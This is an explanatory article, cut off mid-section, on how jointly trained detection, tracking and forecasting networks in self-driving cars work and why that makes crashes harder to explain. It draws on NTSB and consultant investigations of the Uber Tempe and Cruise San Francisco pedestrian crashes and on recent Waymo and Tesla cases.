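# Explaining a self-driving car's crash when detection, tracking and forecasting are learned together

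## How a self-driving car detects, tracks and forecasts, and what joint training changes

Before a self-driving car can choose a path, it has to find the people and vehicles around it (3D detection), keep track of which is which (multi-object tracking), and estimate where each will go next (motion forecasting). For years, engineers built a separate program for each task. Many current systems instead use neural networks whose parts are trained together, and some train the car's own driving plan along with them. When such a car hits somebody, the reason may be unclear even if the log contains everything the network output. Knowing what each stage passes to the next, and in what form, helps explain how this can happen.

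### One pedestrian, from sensor to plan

Suppose a pedestrian walks along a pavement, disappears for a second behind a parked van and then steps into the road.

The car's cameras produce detailed images but do not measure distance. Its lidar bounces laser pulses off the surroundings to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. A first network, the encoder, converts the images, the points or both into a bird's-eye-view map, which is a grid of the scene as seen from above. Each cell of the grid holds a feature vector, a list of numbers that represents a place or an object inside the network and has no label that a person can read.

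The detector receives this map and returns a list of objects. Each has a class, a confidence score and a box with a position, a size and a heading. The entry for our pedestrian might read "pedestrian, 0.87, fourteen metres ahead, three to the right, facing the road". A tenth of a second later the detector returns a new list, with nothing to link the pedestrian's new entry to the previous one.

The tracker makes that connection. It receives the new detections along with its existing tracks, each of which records one object's past positions and learned features. *Building Towards End-to-End Machine Learning Autonomy* (Sun, 2025) describes the tracker at the robotaxi company Motional. That tracker combines what the detector supplies, estimates each object's motion, and decides which new detection belongs to which track, a step called data association. It also opens and closes tracks. While the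 van hides the pedestrian, no detection matches her track, and the tracker must either let the track coast, which means continuing it without new detections, or drop it. If it drops the track, it treats her as a new object with no past and no known speed when she emerges on the far side of the van.

The forecaster receives the tracks, usually with a map of the road, and predicts several possible paths for each object over the next few seconds. The planner uses these paths and the route to plan the car's own path as a series of positions over time. A controller then turns that path into steering and braking.

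### Cascade and joint loss

In a cascade, engineers train each stage separately, and each stage passes a short list of readable numbers to the next. These typically include an object's position, velocity and acceleration, with an estimate of how uncertain each is, according to *PnPNet*, a 2020 paper by Liang, Yang and colleagues from Uber's self-driving unit and the University of Toronto. The tracker is often a Kalman filter, which predicts an object's next state from a model of motion and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement. Its prediction uses only the state immediately before, and Sun reports that trackers of this kind have failed when the detector made an error or something blocked the view.

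Each stage passes only limited information to the next. If the pedestrian glanced over her shoulder at the traffic, the camera recorded it but the bounding box did not, and the forecaster cannot recover it. A later stage also cannot correct an earlier one's mistake. The advantage of the cascade is that an engineer can read everything that passes between stages.

Joint training widens the interface and changes what the early stages learn. A network trains by reducing its loss, a single number that measures how far its outputs fall from the correct answers. In a cascade every stage has a loss of its own. Joint training adds them up:

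L = L_det + a·L_track + b·L_forecast

L_det increases when the model assigns wrong classes or misplaces boxes, L_track increases when it links detections to the wrong tracks, and L_forecast increases with the distance between the forecast path and the path the object took. Engineers choose the constants a and b, which set how heavily tracking and forecasting errors count.

Now take one weight w, one of the millions of adjustable numbers, somewhere in the detector. Training moves w a little in whichever direction lowers L, and the size of the step depends on the slope

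∂L/∂w = ∂L_det/∂w + a·∂L_track/∂w + b·∂L_forecast/∂w

In a cascade, only the first term affects w, because the detector trains only on its own loss. In a joint network, the forecaster takes the detector's feature vector f directly as input, so the forecast error depends on w through f. The chain rule gives the last term: ∂L_forecast/∂w = (∂L_forecast/∂f)·(∂f/∂w).

For example, two pedestrians of the same size might stand at the same spot on a kerb with the same heading, one about to cross and the other waiting for a bus. Their correct boxes are identical, so L_det does not reward representing them differently. L_forecast does, because one pedestrian will walk into the road and the other will stay put. Training therefore adjusts the detector until the two feature vectors differ in some way that the forecaster can use. That difference, which nobody labelled and the box does not show, might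 come from the lean of a body or equally from the bus stop.

### PnPNet

Joint models before PnPNet trained detection and forecasting together and ran the tracker afterwards, outside the network. According to Liang and colleagues, those models used at most about a second of past sensor data and could not follow anyone through a longer occlusion. PnPNet puts the tracker between detection and forecasting and trains all three together.

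Ten times a second, the model takes in up to half a second of lidar data and, if available, a high-definition map. It uses no cameras. A convolutional network turns this input into a bird's-eye-view map, and a small additional network predicts bounding boxes from it. The model keeps two memories, one of past bird's-eye-view maps and one of past tracks.

PnPNet represents the pedestrian by going back through up to 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds. For each frame, it takes the feature vector at her position and combines it with her velocity and the car's. A recurrent network, which processes a sequence in order and carries a summary forward, condenses all this into one vector, h. PnPNet uses h to match her to later detections, correct its estimate of her position and forecast her path.

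The model next matches new detections to existing tracks. A small network scores every possible pairing, and another scores the chance that a detection is a new object. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning items one to one, then picks the set of pairings with the highest total score. The pedestrian behind the van has no detection, so her track is left unmatched. The model then searches the bird's-eye-view map around her last position, within a distance that depends on how fast such an object can move. It scores each cell against h and places her in the highest-scoring one, so she keeps her identity and a position.

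The model uses the updated h to compute a new confidence score and small corrections to her last four positions, then discards duplicates and weak tracks. The forecaster then uses h to predict her positions at half-second intervals for the next three seconds.

Liang and colleagues add the three losses without weights, so a and b both equal 1. The Hungarian algorithm makes discrete choices, which gradients cannot pass through, so they give the scores it uses their own loss. This loss penalises the model unless the correct match scores better than each wrong one by a set margin. They also train the later stages on the model's own detections and tracks, including the errors. They found that using the annotators' correct ones instead led to severe over-fitting.

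They tested the design on 500 recorded clips from North American roads, held back from a collection of about 5,000, and counted even people and vehicles that were completely hidden. Adding the tracker to the model reduced the average forecast error for pedestrians over three seconds from 0.39 to 0.34 metres, measured at the setting where the model finds 60% of them. The largest share of pedestrians the model could find, by a loose standard of overlap, rose from 88.3% to 91.0%. For vehicles, removing the whole tracker raised the forecast error by 18%, and removing only the velocities raised it by about 6%. An explicit record of past motion evidently improved the forecasts beyond what the learned features achieved alone.

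### UniAD

*Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Yang et al., 2023) extended joint training to planning the car's own path. Its system, UniAD, uses only cameras. UniAD's bird's-eye-view map has 200 by 200 cells, each holding 256 numbers. A cell is about half a metre across, so a pedestrian takes up only one or two cells.

UniAD relies mainly on learned queries. A query is a feature vector that the network compares with the map, drawing most heavily on the cells that match it best. This weighted look-up is called attention. In every frame, UniAD uses 900 queries to find new objects. The query that detects our pedestrian becomes a track query. The network updates this vector and uses it to find her again in the next frame, so it needs no separate matching step while the car drives. When the van hides her, the query's confidence score drops, but Hu and colleagues set UniAD to delete the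 query only after the score has stayed below 0.35 for two seconds.

The pedestrian's query and current position then pass to the forecasting module, MotionFormer. There the query exchanges information with the queries for other road users, with those for lanes and crossings, and with the part of the map around the point she seems to be heading for. The module returns six possible paths for her over the next six seconds. An extra query for the car itself goes through the same exchange. Another module predicts which cells will be occupied over the next two seconds.

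The planner combines the car's query with a command such as "turn left", uses the bird's-eye-view map again, and outputs six points along the car's planned path over the next three seconds. A final calculation moves those points away from the cells that the network predicts will be occupied.

UniAD produces boxes, tracks and forecasts that a person can inspect. But the next module takes the 256-number vector with the position attached, never the box by itself. The planner also has its own access to the map. Hu and colleagues show a scene in which the planner attended strongly to two cars that the tracker had missed, one of them in both of the frames shown. They reasonably count this as robustness, but it also means that the list of detected objects omits some of what the plan responded to.

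Training has two stages. The first trains only tracking (which here includes detection) and mapping. The second trains everything together on the sum of five losses, for tracking, mapping, forecasting, occupancy and planning. To save memory, Hu and colleagues freeze the image network in both stages and the encoder that builds the bird's-eye-view map in the second. This complicates applying the formula above, because forecasting and planning errors change the queries and the modules that update them, but not the encoder that builds the map.

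*End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) reports that UniAD won the 2023 best paper award at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, but that Hu and colleagues had validated it only in open loop, on recordings where the traffic doesn't respond to the network's plans. It also ran at only 1.8 frames a second on a data-centre processor. PnPNet and UniAD are both now-historical research designs, and neither describes a car on the road in 2026.

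### Designs of 2025 and 2026

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls UniAD a conceptual turning point. The later models it lists include VAD and VADv2, which replace dense grids with a more compact vector description of the scene, and PARA-Drive, which runs its modules in parallel for speed. Some newer models still perform the full set of tasks. *UniLION* (2025) produces detections, tracks, a road map, occupancy, forecasts and a plan from one shared set of bird's-eye-view features. *Divide and Merge* (2025) separates the features that describe how an object moves from those that describe what it is.

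A joint model may not need a tracker. *MASAR* (Bencheikh Lehocine, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026), from Mercedes-Benz and the Munich University of Applied Sciences, notes that tracks from cameras are noisy and that earlier researchers got worse forecasts when they used them. Its model has no tracker. For each object in the current frame, it generates several possible past paths, compares each with stored features from earlier frames, and forecasts from the best fit. On nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, the best of its six forecasts was off by 0.55 metres on average, against 0.71 for UniAD and 1.15 for a camera version of PnPNet. A log from a model like this would contain a new reconstruction of the pedestrian's past path at every frame instead of one continuous track.

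*Driving on Registers* (Kirby, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that produces a plan more directly. It compresses the features from all cameras into a small number of vectors, from which one module proposes paths for the car and another scores them, with readable sub-scores for qualities such as safety and efficiency. Motional has published a more modest step, in which Sun describes one network that does all the tracker's jobs at once but still comes between detection and forecasting. The eventual aim is a fully joint system.

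### End-to-end driving models and what the companies say

PnPNet and MASAR are trained jointly for perception and forecasting. They predict the paths of other road users and leave the car's own path to a separate planner. Their losses contain no term for the car's own driving, so planning errors never affected how they represent a pedestrian. An end-to-end driving model is a network trained as a whole from sensor data to the car's planned path. Some of these models, such as UniAD, keep labelled intermediate tasks, while others have none. *Fully Unified Motion Planning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes early models that learned to drive with no training signal for detection, mapping or forecasting, and attributes poor interpretability and difficult optimisation to that omission.

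In public debate, people use "end-to-end" for all of this. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo as saying that the term describes how a system is trained, not its architecture, and that a system with modules can still be trained end to end.

Waymo's cars appear to combine joint training with explicit intermediate outputs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes components that pass learned vectors to one another, with error signals running back through the whole model during training. The model also outputs explicit objects, their attributes and elements of the road, and a separate onboard layer checks every path before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) favours fewer and larger models but warns of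 "black box failures" in networks that go directly from pixels to steering commands. It describes the checking layer as using AI to test paths against physical limits and traffic law. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar". Waymo says it uses joint training itself, but it objects to systems with no explicit objects in the middle and no independent check at the end.

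Tesla, by contrast, uses one continuously trained network for perception, planning and control. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, explained why in a post on X, which Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) dates to 25 October 2025. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* quotes him as saying that "the gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". One reason he gives, according to the text of the post reproduced in qwagrox's *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, is that the interface between perception, prediction and planning is "ill-defined". Elluswamy has also acknowledged a drawback, telling a conference that Tesla used to work in explicit modules "because it was so much easier to debug".

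The British company Wayve, which sells its driving software to carmakers such as Nissan, also says that it trains a single network for the whole task, and Axios puts Waabi in the same group. The labels may exaggerate the differences. Understanding AI notes that Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", about which little is public, and suggests that Waymo's rivals may play down how modular their systems are because simplicity appeals to investors. Waymo has an interest too, because the standards it wants regulators to adopt would favour its long head start, according to Axios. These are all companies' descriptions of their own products, so an investigator would want to examine the network in the particular car before relying on them.

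### Four terms for asking why

A porch light can illustrate the remaining terms. Suppose it has a timer and a motion sensor, and it comes on at eight one evening just as a cat walks past. A neighbour concludes that the cat set it off.

The neighbour has given something like a post hoc explanation, which in machine learning is an explanation computed after training for a neural network that wasn't designed to produce one. A faithful explanation names what actually determined the output, not just a plausible reason. If the sensor points too high to detect a cat and the timer did the switching, the neighbour's account is plausible but unfaithful.

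A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. Here the variables are the timer, the sensor and the light, and one equation sets the light to on whenever the timer or the sensor is on. Intervening means setting one variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever normally determines it, and observing what changes. For example, one could switch the timer off, wait for the cat and see whether the porch stays dark. Intervening on a network like UniAD would mean overwriting some of the 256 numbers in the pedestrian's vector, running the later modules again and comparing the two planned paths.

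## What investigators have been able to establish after real crashes

An investigator trying to explain a self-driving car's crash has six questions to answer:

1. What did the sensors record?
2. What did the system take the objects around the car to be?
3. What did it expect them to do?
4. What did it choose to do?
5. Why did it choose that?
6. What change would have avoided the crash?

A car can log what it sensed, recognised, predicted and chose, provided that the system computes these things in readable form and somebody saves them. Explaining why the car acted as it did is harder, because one explanation can lead to another question. If the car didn't brake because it predicted that a pedestrian would stay put, investigators can still ask why it predicted that. The answer may be a rule that an engineer wrote or something a network learned. Investigators also have to calculate or simulate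 what would have avoided the crash, because a log only records what happened.

Public investigations of two pedestrian crashes are detailed enough to apply these questions to. In both cars, the software passed human-readable objects and tracks from one stage to the next, which made the crashes easier to investigate than a jointly trained system's would be.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road away from any crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

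Uber's system predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of continuing along that lane. An object classed as "other", meaning unknown, got no goal, and the system treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions.

The woman came from the car's left. The car was in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph (72 km/h). Its log contained the following:

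| Seconds before impact | Class | Usable history | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, first detection | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later classes) | None | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Yes | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Lost at each change | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
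| 2.6 | Bicycle | None | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Yes | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | None | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | None | In the car's own lane, fully in its path |

The system detected her early enough, but it never classified her as a pedestrian and never predicted that she would walk across the road. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways.

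The lost history is probably only part of the explanation. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the class stayed the same, so the system had a growing record of her movement, but it still predicted that the "bicycle" would continue along the left lane. The goal it had assigned to her evidently also strongly influenced that prediction.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the system to use. Uber had programmed a one-second delay for such emergencies, called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. During the delay the system withheld braking while it checked the hazard. The operator could take over, but the system gave the operator no alert during that time. The car travelled nearly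 19 metres in that second.

When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system still could not avoid the collision within its limits. Uber had not designed it to brake hard when braking could only make a collision less severe, so it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The log also shows why the car was already losing speed in the last second and a half. It was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, under a plan it had made 3.6 seconds before impact. Someone who had only the speed trace might wrongly conclude that the car was reacting to the pedestrian.

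Investigators could reach this explanation because the car had recorded the object's class and predicted path at each moment. These records let them find the written rule that discarded the object's history when its class changed. Without the records, they would have known only that the car detected something 5.6 seconds before the crash and did not brake for it.

The investigators did not have to look inside the classifier. The NTSB attributes both the wrong class and the wrong path to the absence of a crosswalk, because Uber's design made no allowance for jaywalkers. This explains the missing goal, but it explains the wrong class less well, since the NTSB also says the system could classify people away from crosswalks as pedestrians and predict their paths from their speed. The timeline does not show what in the lidar data made the class change so often.

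Two companies simulated what would have avoided the crash. Volvo tested its own factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber's setup switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's walking speed and angle. Its braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked ideally.

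Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber found that the newer version recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. By then Uber had, among other things, made the system keep an object's history when its class changed, allowed for jaywalking and removed the one-second delay. The result supports the changes as a set, but we can't tell from it which of them mattered, or why the new version classified her correctly when the old one had not.

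Investigators also depended on Uber for the record of the crash. Uber gave them a summary of the data and, at their request, a playback. They found that Uber's data on the car's motion agreed with data from Volvo's own modules, but Uber's log was the only source for the object classes and predicted paths.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, which had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She had looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The agency listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. In its findings, it treated the perception software's failings as a risk that Uber should have managed, and it could reach that conclusion without knowing why the classifier erred.

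### San Francisco, October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car in the next lane. The driverless car, which belonged to General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, hit her, stopped for about a twentieth of a second, then drove on and dragged her about six metres.

Cruise (2024) commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and later filed it with California's utilities regulator, along with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines in these documents and disputed some of their conclusions.

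The car first detected the pedestrian 38 seconds before hitting her, classified her correctly and tracked her as she crossed in front of it. It sped up by about 8 mph while she was in its lane because its forecaster, a learned network, predicted correctly that she would be gone before it arrived. Koopman objects that California law requires drivers to slow down for someone in a crosswalk. His objection is based on the recorded speed and prediction, and it would hold regardless of why the network made that prediction.

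She then stopped in the Nissan's lane, with oncoming traffic blocking her way. At least 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car hit her, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with the two colliding. But the planner only checked whether either of them would obstruct the Cruise car, not what would happen if they hit each other.

The Nissan struck the pedestrian 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, and carried her on its bonnet and then its roof. Within a second of the first impact, the Cruise car's tracking of her became intermittent. She landed in its lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and it last classified her correctly at 0.3 seconds. It still detected something in the road ahead, and began to brake and steer 0.25 seconds before impact. It hit her at 18.6 mph, only half a mile per hour slower than before it braked.

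The car then had to judge what kind of collision this was. Exponent reconstructed the process as follows:

1. The collision detector registered a contact and looked up the latest tracking information to find out where the object was.
2. Just before impact, the lidar sensors that supplied this information could see little of the pedestrian except one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The track therefore put her beside the car when she was in front of it.
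3. The system concluded that it had suffered a side impact. Cruise had programmed a milder response for that than for a frontal one: the car would pull over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop.
4. The car had already stopped in the outermost lane, so it should have had nowhere further to go. But its stored map had the wrong label for the edge of that lane, and the system rejected the spot and drove on.

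The car reached 7.7 mph. Its wheels then turned at different rates because her body resisted its movement, which put the system into a fault state and triggered a stop. It came to rest 8.8 seconds after the first impact. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, and the system briefly detected them but never classified or tracked them.

Here, investigators could explain what happened from the position in the pedestrian's track and the "side impact" result that followed from it. Exponent ruled out her changing class, an easy thing to blame after Tempe, as a factor in the second movement, because Cruise's collision rules treated every object other than a vehicle as a pedestrian. The system would have pulled over whether it had classified her as a person or as an unknown object.

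Exponent's engineers spent several days at Cruise going through the perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame, and they interviewed Cruise staff about how the software made decisions. Without analysing the inside of any network, they explained why the car moved again. They relied on Cruise for their material and could not guarantee that it was complete. Cruise published their analysis with large parts blacked out, so outsiders can check the sequence of events better than the perception data behind it.

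The rules that Exponent describes seem to make it fairly clear what would have avoided the dragging. If the system had correctly classified the collision as a "frontal impact", the car would have made an emergency stop, and with a correct map it could probably have stayed where it was. Whether the car could have avoided hitting her at all is more contentious. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have prevented contact, but it concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the system had reacted to the Nissan hitting her.

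Koopman argues that the car had time to stop and several earlier warnings, including a pedestrian standing in a traffic lane and a car heading for her. The calculation supports his argument, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the last moment for braking. Exponent also compared the car with human drivers, who typically need two to three seconds to respond to something unexpected at night. It did list the car's failure to anticipate that she might enter its lane as a contributing factor. But to anticipate this, the system would have needed to forecast what happens to a person after a collision. To determine whether Cruise's network could have learned to do so, investigators would need evidence about the network and its training, as well as the log of this crash.

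Regulators had trouble even learning that the dragging had happened. More than 100 Cruise employees knew of it before the company briefed officials on 3 October. Cruise staff did not mention it in the briefings because they planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the car's second movement from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the briefings.

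### Texas, Santa Monica and Austin, 2026

Three cases under investigation in 2026 involve newer systems, and the public record on them is much thinner.

After a fatal crash in Texas, a Tesla's logs reportedly showed that the driver had pressed the accelerator (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, July 2026). Full Self-Driving is Tesla's driver-assistance software, which a human must supervise. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, is also investigating the crash.

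If the driver was setting the speed with the pedal, how the network planned can't explain the speed, because the car was no longer following the network's plan. Investigators would need to know how it planned only to explain what came earlier, for instance if something the car did had prompted the driver to press the pedal. An override can also come far too late to explain a crash, as it did in Tempe, where the operator took over before impact.

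In Santa Monica, California, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises the NTSB's preliminary findings. The child got out of the last of five vehicles queuing in the opposite direction and crossed quickly in front of it. The vehicle ahead of hers was a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. The NTSB found that the Waymo was travelling at 17 mph, braked, and hit her near its front right headlight. She had minor injuries.

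Much of this explanation could come from ordinary records of when the car first detected her, when it started to brake and how far away she was. If it braked as soon as she came into view, the remaining question is whether 17 mph was too fast beside a queue of cars outside a school. People can judge that without knowing how the network arrived at the speed. But Waymo's engineers would want to know whether the system had allowed for a child it could not yet see. If a network learned to do that, the position and speed of visible objects may not reveal it.

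The Austin case involved no collision. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. The car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB reports that the worker answered "No" and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and the Waymo had been the first to stop for it.

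A human error explains this pass well enough. The logged question and answer show what changed the car's behaviour, so nobody has to interpret a network to understand it. It is less clear why the car had to ask when the signals were in plain view, or why one wrong answer was enough to send it past the bus.

The explanation also doesn't cover the other cases in Austin. The city's school district counted at least 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars, and the passes continued after Waymo issued a recall and a software update in December 2025, according to School Bus Fleet. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB is investigating another pass, on 25 March 2026, and cases in which Waymo cars drove past lowered railway barriers. Koopman estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that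 the NTSB's final report may take one to two years.

The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school bus hours, which would have prevented passes at those times whatever their cause. As Koopman notes, Waymo refused. But to fix the software, Waymo has to know what went wrong in each case. Engineers should be able to tell from the logs whether a car failed to recognise the bus's signals or recognised them and drove on anyway. If it failed to recognise them even after the update, the log may contain only the wrong output, and engineers would have to examine the network to find out what produced it.

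## Why joint training hides the reason for an error

When a log contains only a wrong output, engineers must look for the cause in the software that produced it. In a cascade, they can work backwards. If the car hit a pedestrian because it forecast that she would stay still, they check the track used for that forecast, then the detections used for the track, to find the earliest mistake. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of End-to-End Driving*, call this a major advantage of modular systems, as do Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024), in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Both surveys contrast modular systems with networks that turn sensor data directly into driving commands, with no intermediate outputs to check.

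PnPNet and UniAD fall between these extremes. They still output boxes, tracks and forecasts, so engineers can look for the cause of an error by checking these outputs in reverse order. But the forecast may be wrong even when every box is correct, and then this search doesn't find the cause.

### Identical boxes, different forecasts

In PnPNet, three steps lead from the pedestrian's detections to her forecast:

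f = merge(F(u, v), velocities)

h = LSTM(f from each frame so far)

forecast = predict(h)

F(u, v) is the feature vector at the centre of her box on the bird's-eye-view map, and the LSTM is the recurrent network that condenses her history. These equations use the box's centre and her velocity, which comes from comparing the box with earlier ones, but not the box's size or heading. Anything else the forecaster uses about her comes from F.

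Pedestrians with identical boxes in every frame can therefore get different forecasts, like the two people on the kerb, and an investigator comparing their logs would not find the reason. The network computes each cell of the map from a patch of the surrounding scene, so the difference may come from the pedestrians' surroundings.

Engineers want the forecaster to have this extra information. Tampuu and colleagues give the example of a hidden car at night whose headlights reflect off other objects. A network that learns its own features could infer from the reflections that the car is there, which a forecaster given only a list of boxes couldn't do. But if the self-driving car braked for the hidden car and another driver hit it from behind, the list of detected objects might contain no reason for braking.

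### Errors that cancel out

Joint training lets later stages correct earlier ones, but a later stage can come to depend on the mistakes it corrects.

Suppose the detector places pedestrians who stand beside vans 30 centimetres too far from the road. The forecaster trains on these detections, so it learns to shift its forecasts 30 centimetres towards the road. The errors cancel, so the forecasts are accurate. Then the car passes an unusual van, and the detector gets the pedestrian's position right. The forecaster still makes its usual shift and wrongly predicts that the pedestrian will step into the lane, so the car swerves. The detector was correct, and the forecaster did what had reduced its loss throughout training. If engineers repaired only the detector, they would make the forecasts worse in every case where the errors used to cancel.

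The detection loss limits this kind of dependence because it directly penalises misplaced boxes. It does not limit the feature vectors in this way, because there are no correct values to compare them with.

Tests of PnPNet show how hard it is to assign credit or blame to each part of the model. Liang and colleagues measured how well it found vehicles by average precision, a score out of 100 that also penalises false alarms. The score fell by 2.2 points when they removed the whole tracker, but by 7.9 when they removed only the step that recalculates each track's confidence. The second drop was probably larger because the tracker collects candidate objects from several sources and needs the new confidence scores to rank them. An engineer who looks for the faulty stage by removing one at a time will therefore get an answer that depends on which other parts remain.

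### Old frames in the track's memory

Uber's software threw away an object's history whenever its class changed. A learned tracker can have the opposite problem, because it retains the effects of frames that no longer look relevant. In PnPNet's recurrent network, the frame from k steps ago affects the current summary through a chain of k updates:

∂h_t/∂f_(t−k) = (∂h_t/∂h_(t−1)) · … · (∂h_(t−k+1)/∂h_(t−k)) · (∂h_(t−k)/∂f_(t−k))

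Each factor can weaken the old frame's effect, strengthen it or mix it with something else.

A cyclist might pass in front of the pedestrian 1.2 seconds before a crash, so that for one frame the feature vector at her position combines the two of them. Her detection would be correct again a tenth of a second later, and the last frame before the crash would look faultless. But the mixed vector would remain part of her history, and an investigator could not find it in h because h does not store each frame separately.

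These old frames do affect forecasts. Liang and colleagues found that a longer history hardly changed how well PnPNet detected objects but made its forecasts more accurate, up to about 16 frames. PnPNet uses no frames older than that, but in UniAD an early frame could in principle influence the track query for as long as the track lasts.

### Several meanings in one number

UniAD describes each object with 256 numbers but may need to represent far more than 256 properties of it. Networks commonly handle this by using the same numbers for several properties.

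In a toy version, the network encodes three properties of a pedestrian in two numbers, both starting at 0. It adds 1 to the first number if she is leaning forward, adds 1 to the second if she is a child, and subtracts 1 from both if she is waiting at a bus stop. A leaning adult away from any bus stop is (1, 0). A leaning child at a bus stop is (0, 0), the same as an upright adult away from any bus stop. This confusion does little harm to the network's training performance if leaning children at bus stops were rare in its training data.

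No single number here represents only leaning. If an investigator set the first number to zero to see the effect of removing the lean, that would also change what the vector represents about the bus stop. In a real network, the overlaps involve hundreds of numbers, and nobody has written down the rules.

### How a cyclist's score can change a pedestrian's track

Data association creates another kind of dependence, this time between road users. Take two existing tracks, T1 for a pedestrian standing at the kerb and T2 for a cyclist riding past her. The detector has just returned two new detections, D1 and D2. D1 is really the pedestrian and D2 the cyclist. The tracker scores each possible match:

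| | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|
| T1 (pedestrian) | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| T2 (cyclist) | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The matching algorithm picks the set of pairs with the highest total score. Matching T1 to D1 and T2 to D2 gives 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7. The swapped matches give 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3, so the tracker picks the correct pairs.

Now suppose glare or a flapping coat lowers the score for T2 and D2 from 0.8 to 0.3, and the other three scores stay the same. The correct matches now total 0.9 + 0.3 = 1.2, and the swapped ones still total 1.3. The tracker gives the cyclist's detection to the pedestrian's track. The match between T1 and D1 still has the highest score in the table, and nothing about the pedestrian has changed. (PnPNet can also treat a detection as a new object. In this example, it would do so only if D2's score for being new exceeded 0.4.)

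The error then affects the forecast. PnPNet estimates velocity from the change in position between frames. If the cyclist is half a metre further into the road, the pedestrian seems to have moved half a metre in a tenth of a second, or 5 metres per second, the speed of a fast run. Her history also includes the feature vector of a cyclist in a traffic lane. The forecaster may now predict that she will run in front of the car, and the car may brake hard for someone who is standing still. PnPNet's corrections to recent positions might reduce the jump, but both those corrections and the next frame's matching scores depend on the same incorrect history.

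A cascade that matches objects this way can make the same swap, but its scores often come from distances or overlaps between boxes, which an engineer can recalculate by hand. PnPNet's scores come from a network that compares feature vectors. A good log would show the pedestrian's sudden jump. If it also included the scores, an investigator could work out that the 0.3 caused the swap, but not why the network gave the cyclist that score. UniAD has no matching step, so it has no such scores to log.

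### Correlations that stand in for causes

The network's output is hard to trace to a cause, and that cause may be a poor reason for the output. In what researchers call causal confusion, or shortcut learning, the network relies on things that accompanied the right answer in its training data without causing it.

*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a well-known demonstration by de Haan and colleagues that a network learning to drive by imitation can learn to brake when the brake indicator is lit, because the two always go together in recordings of human drivers. The light is an effect of braking, so a network that waits for it will do badly when it has to decide for itself whether to brake.

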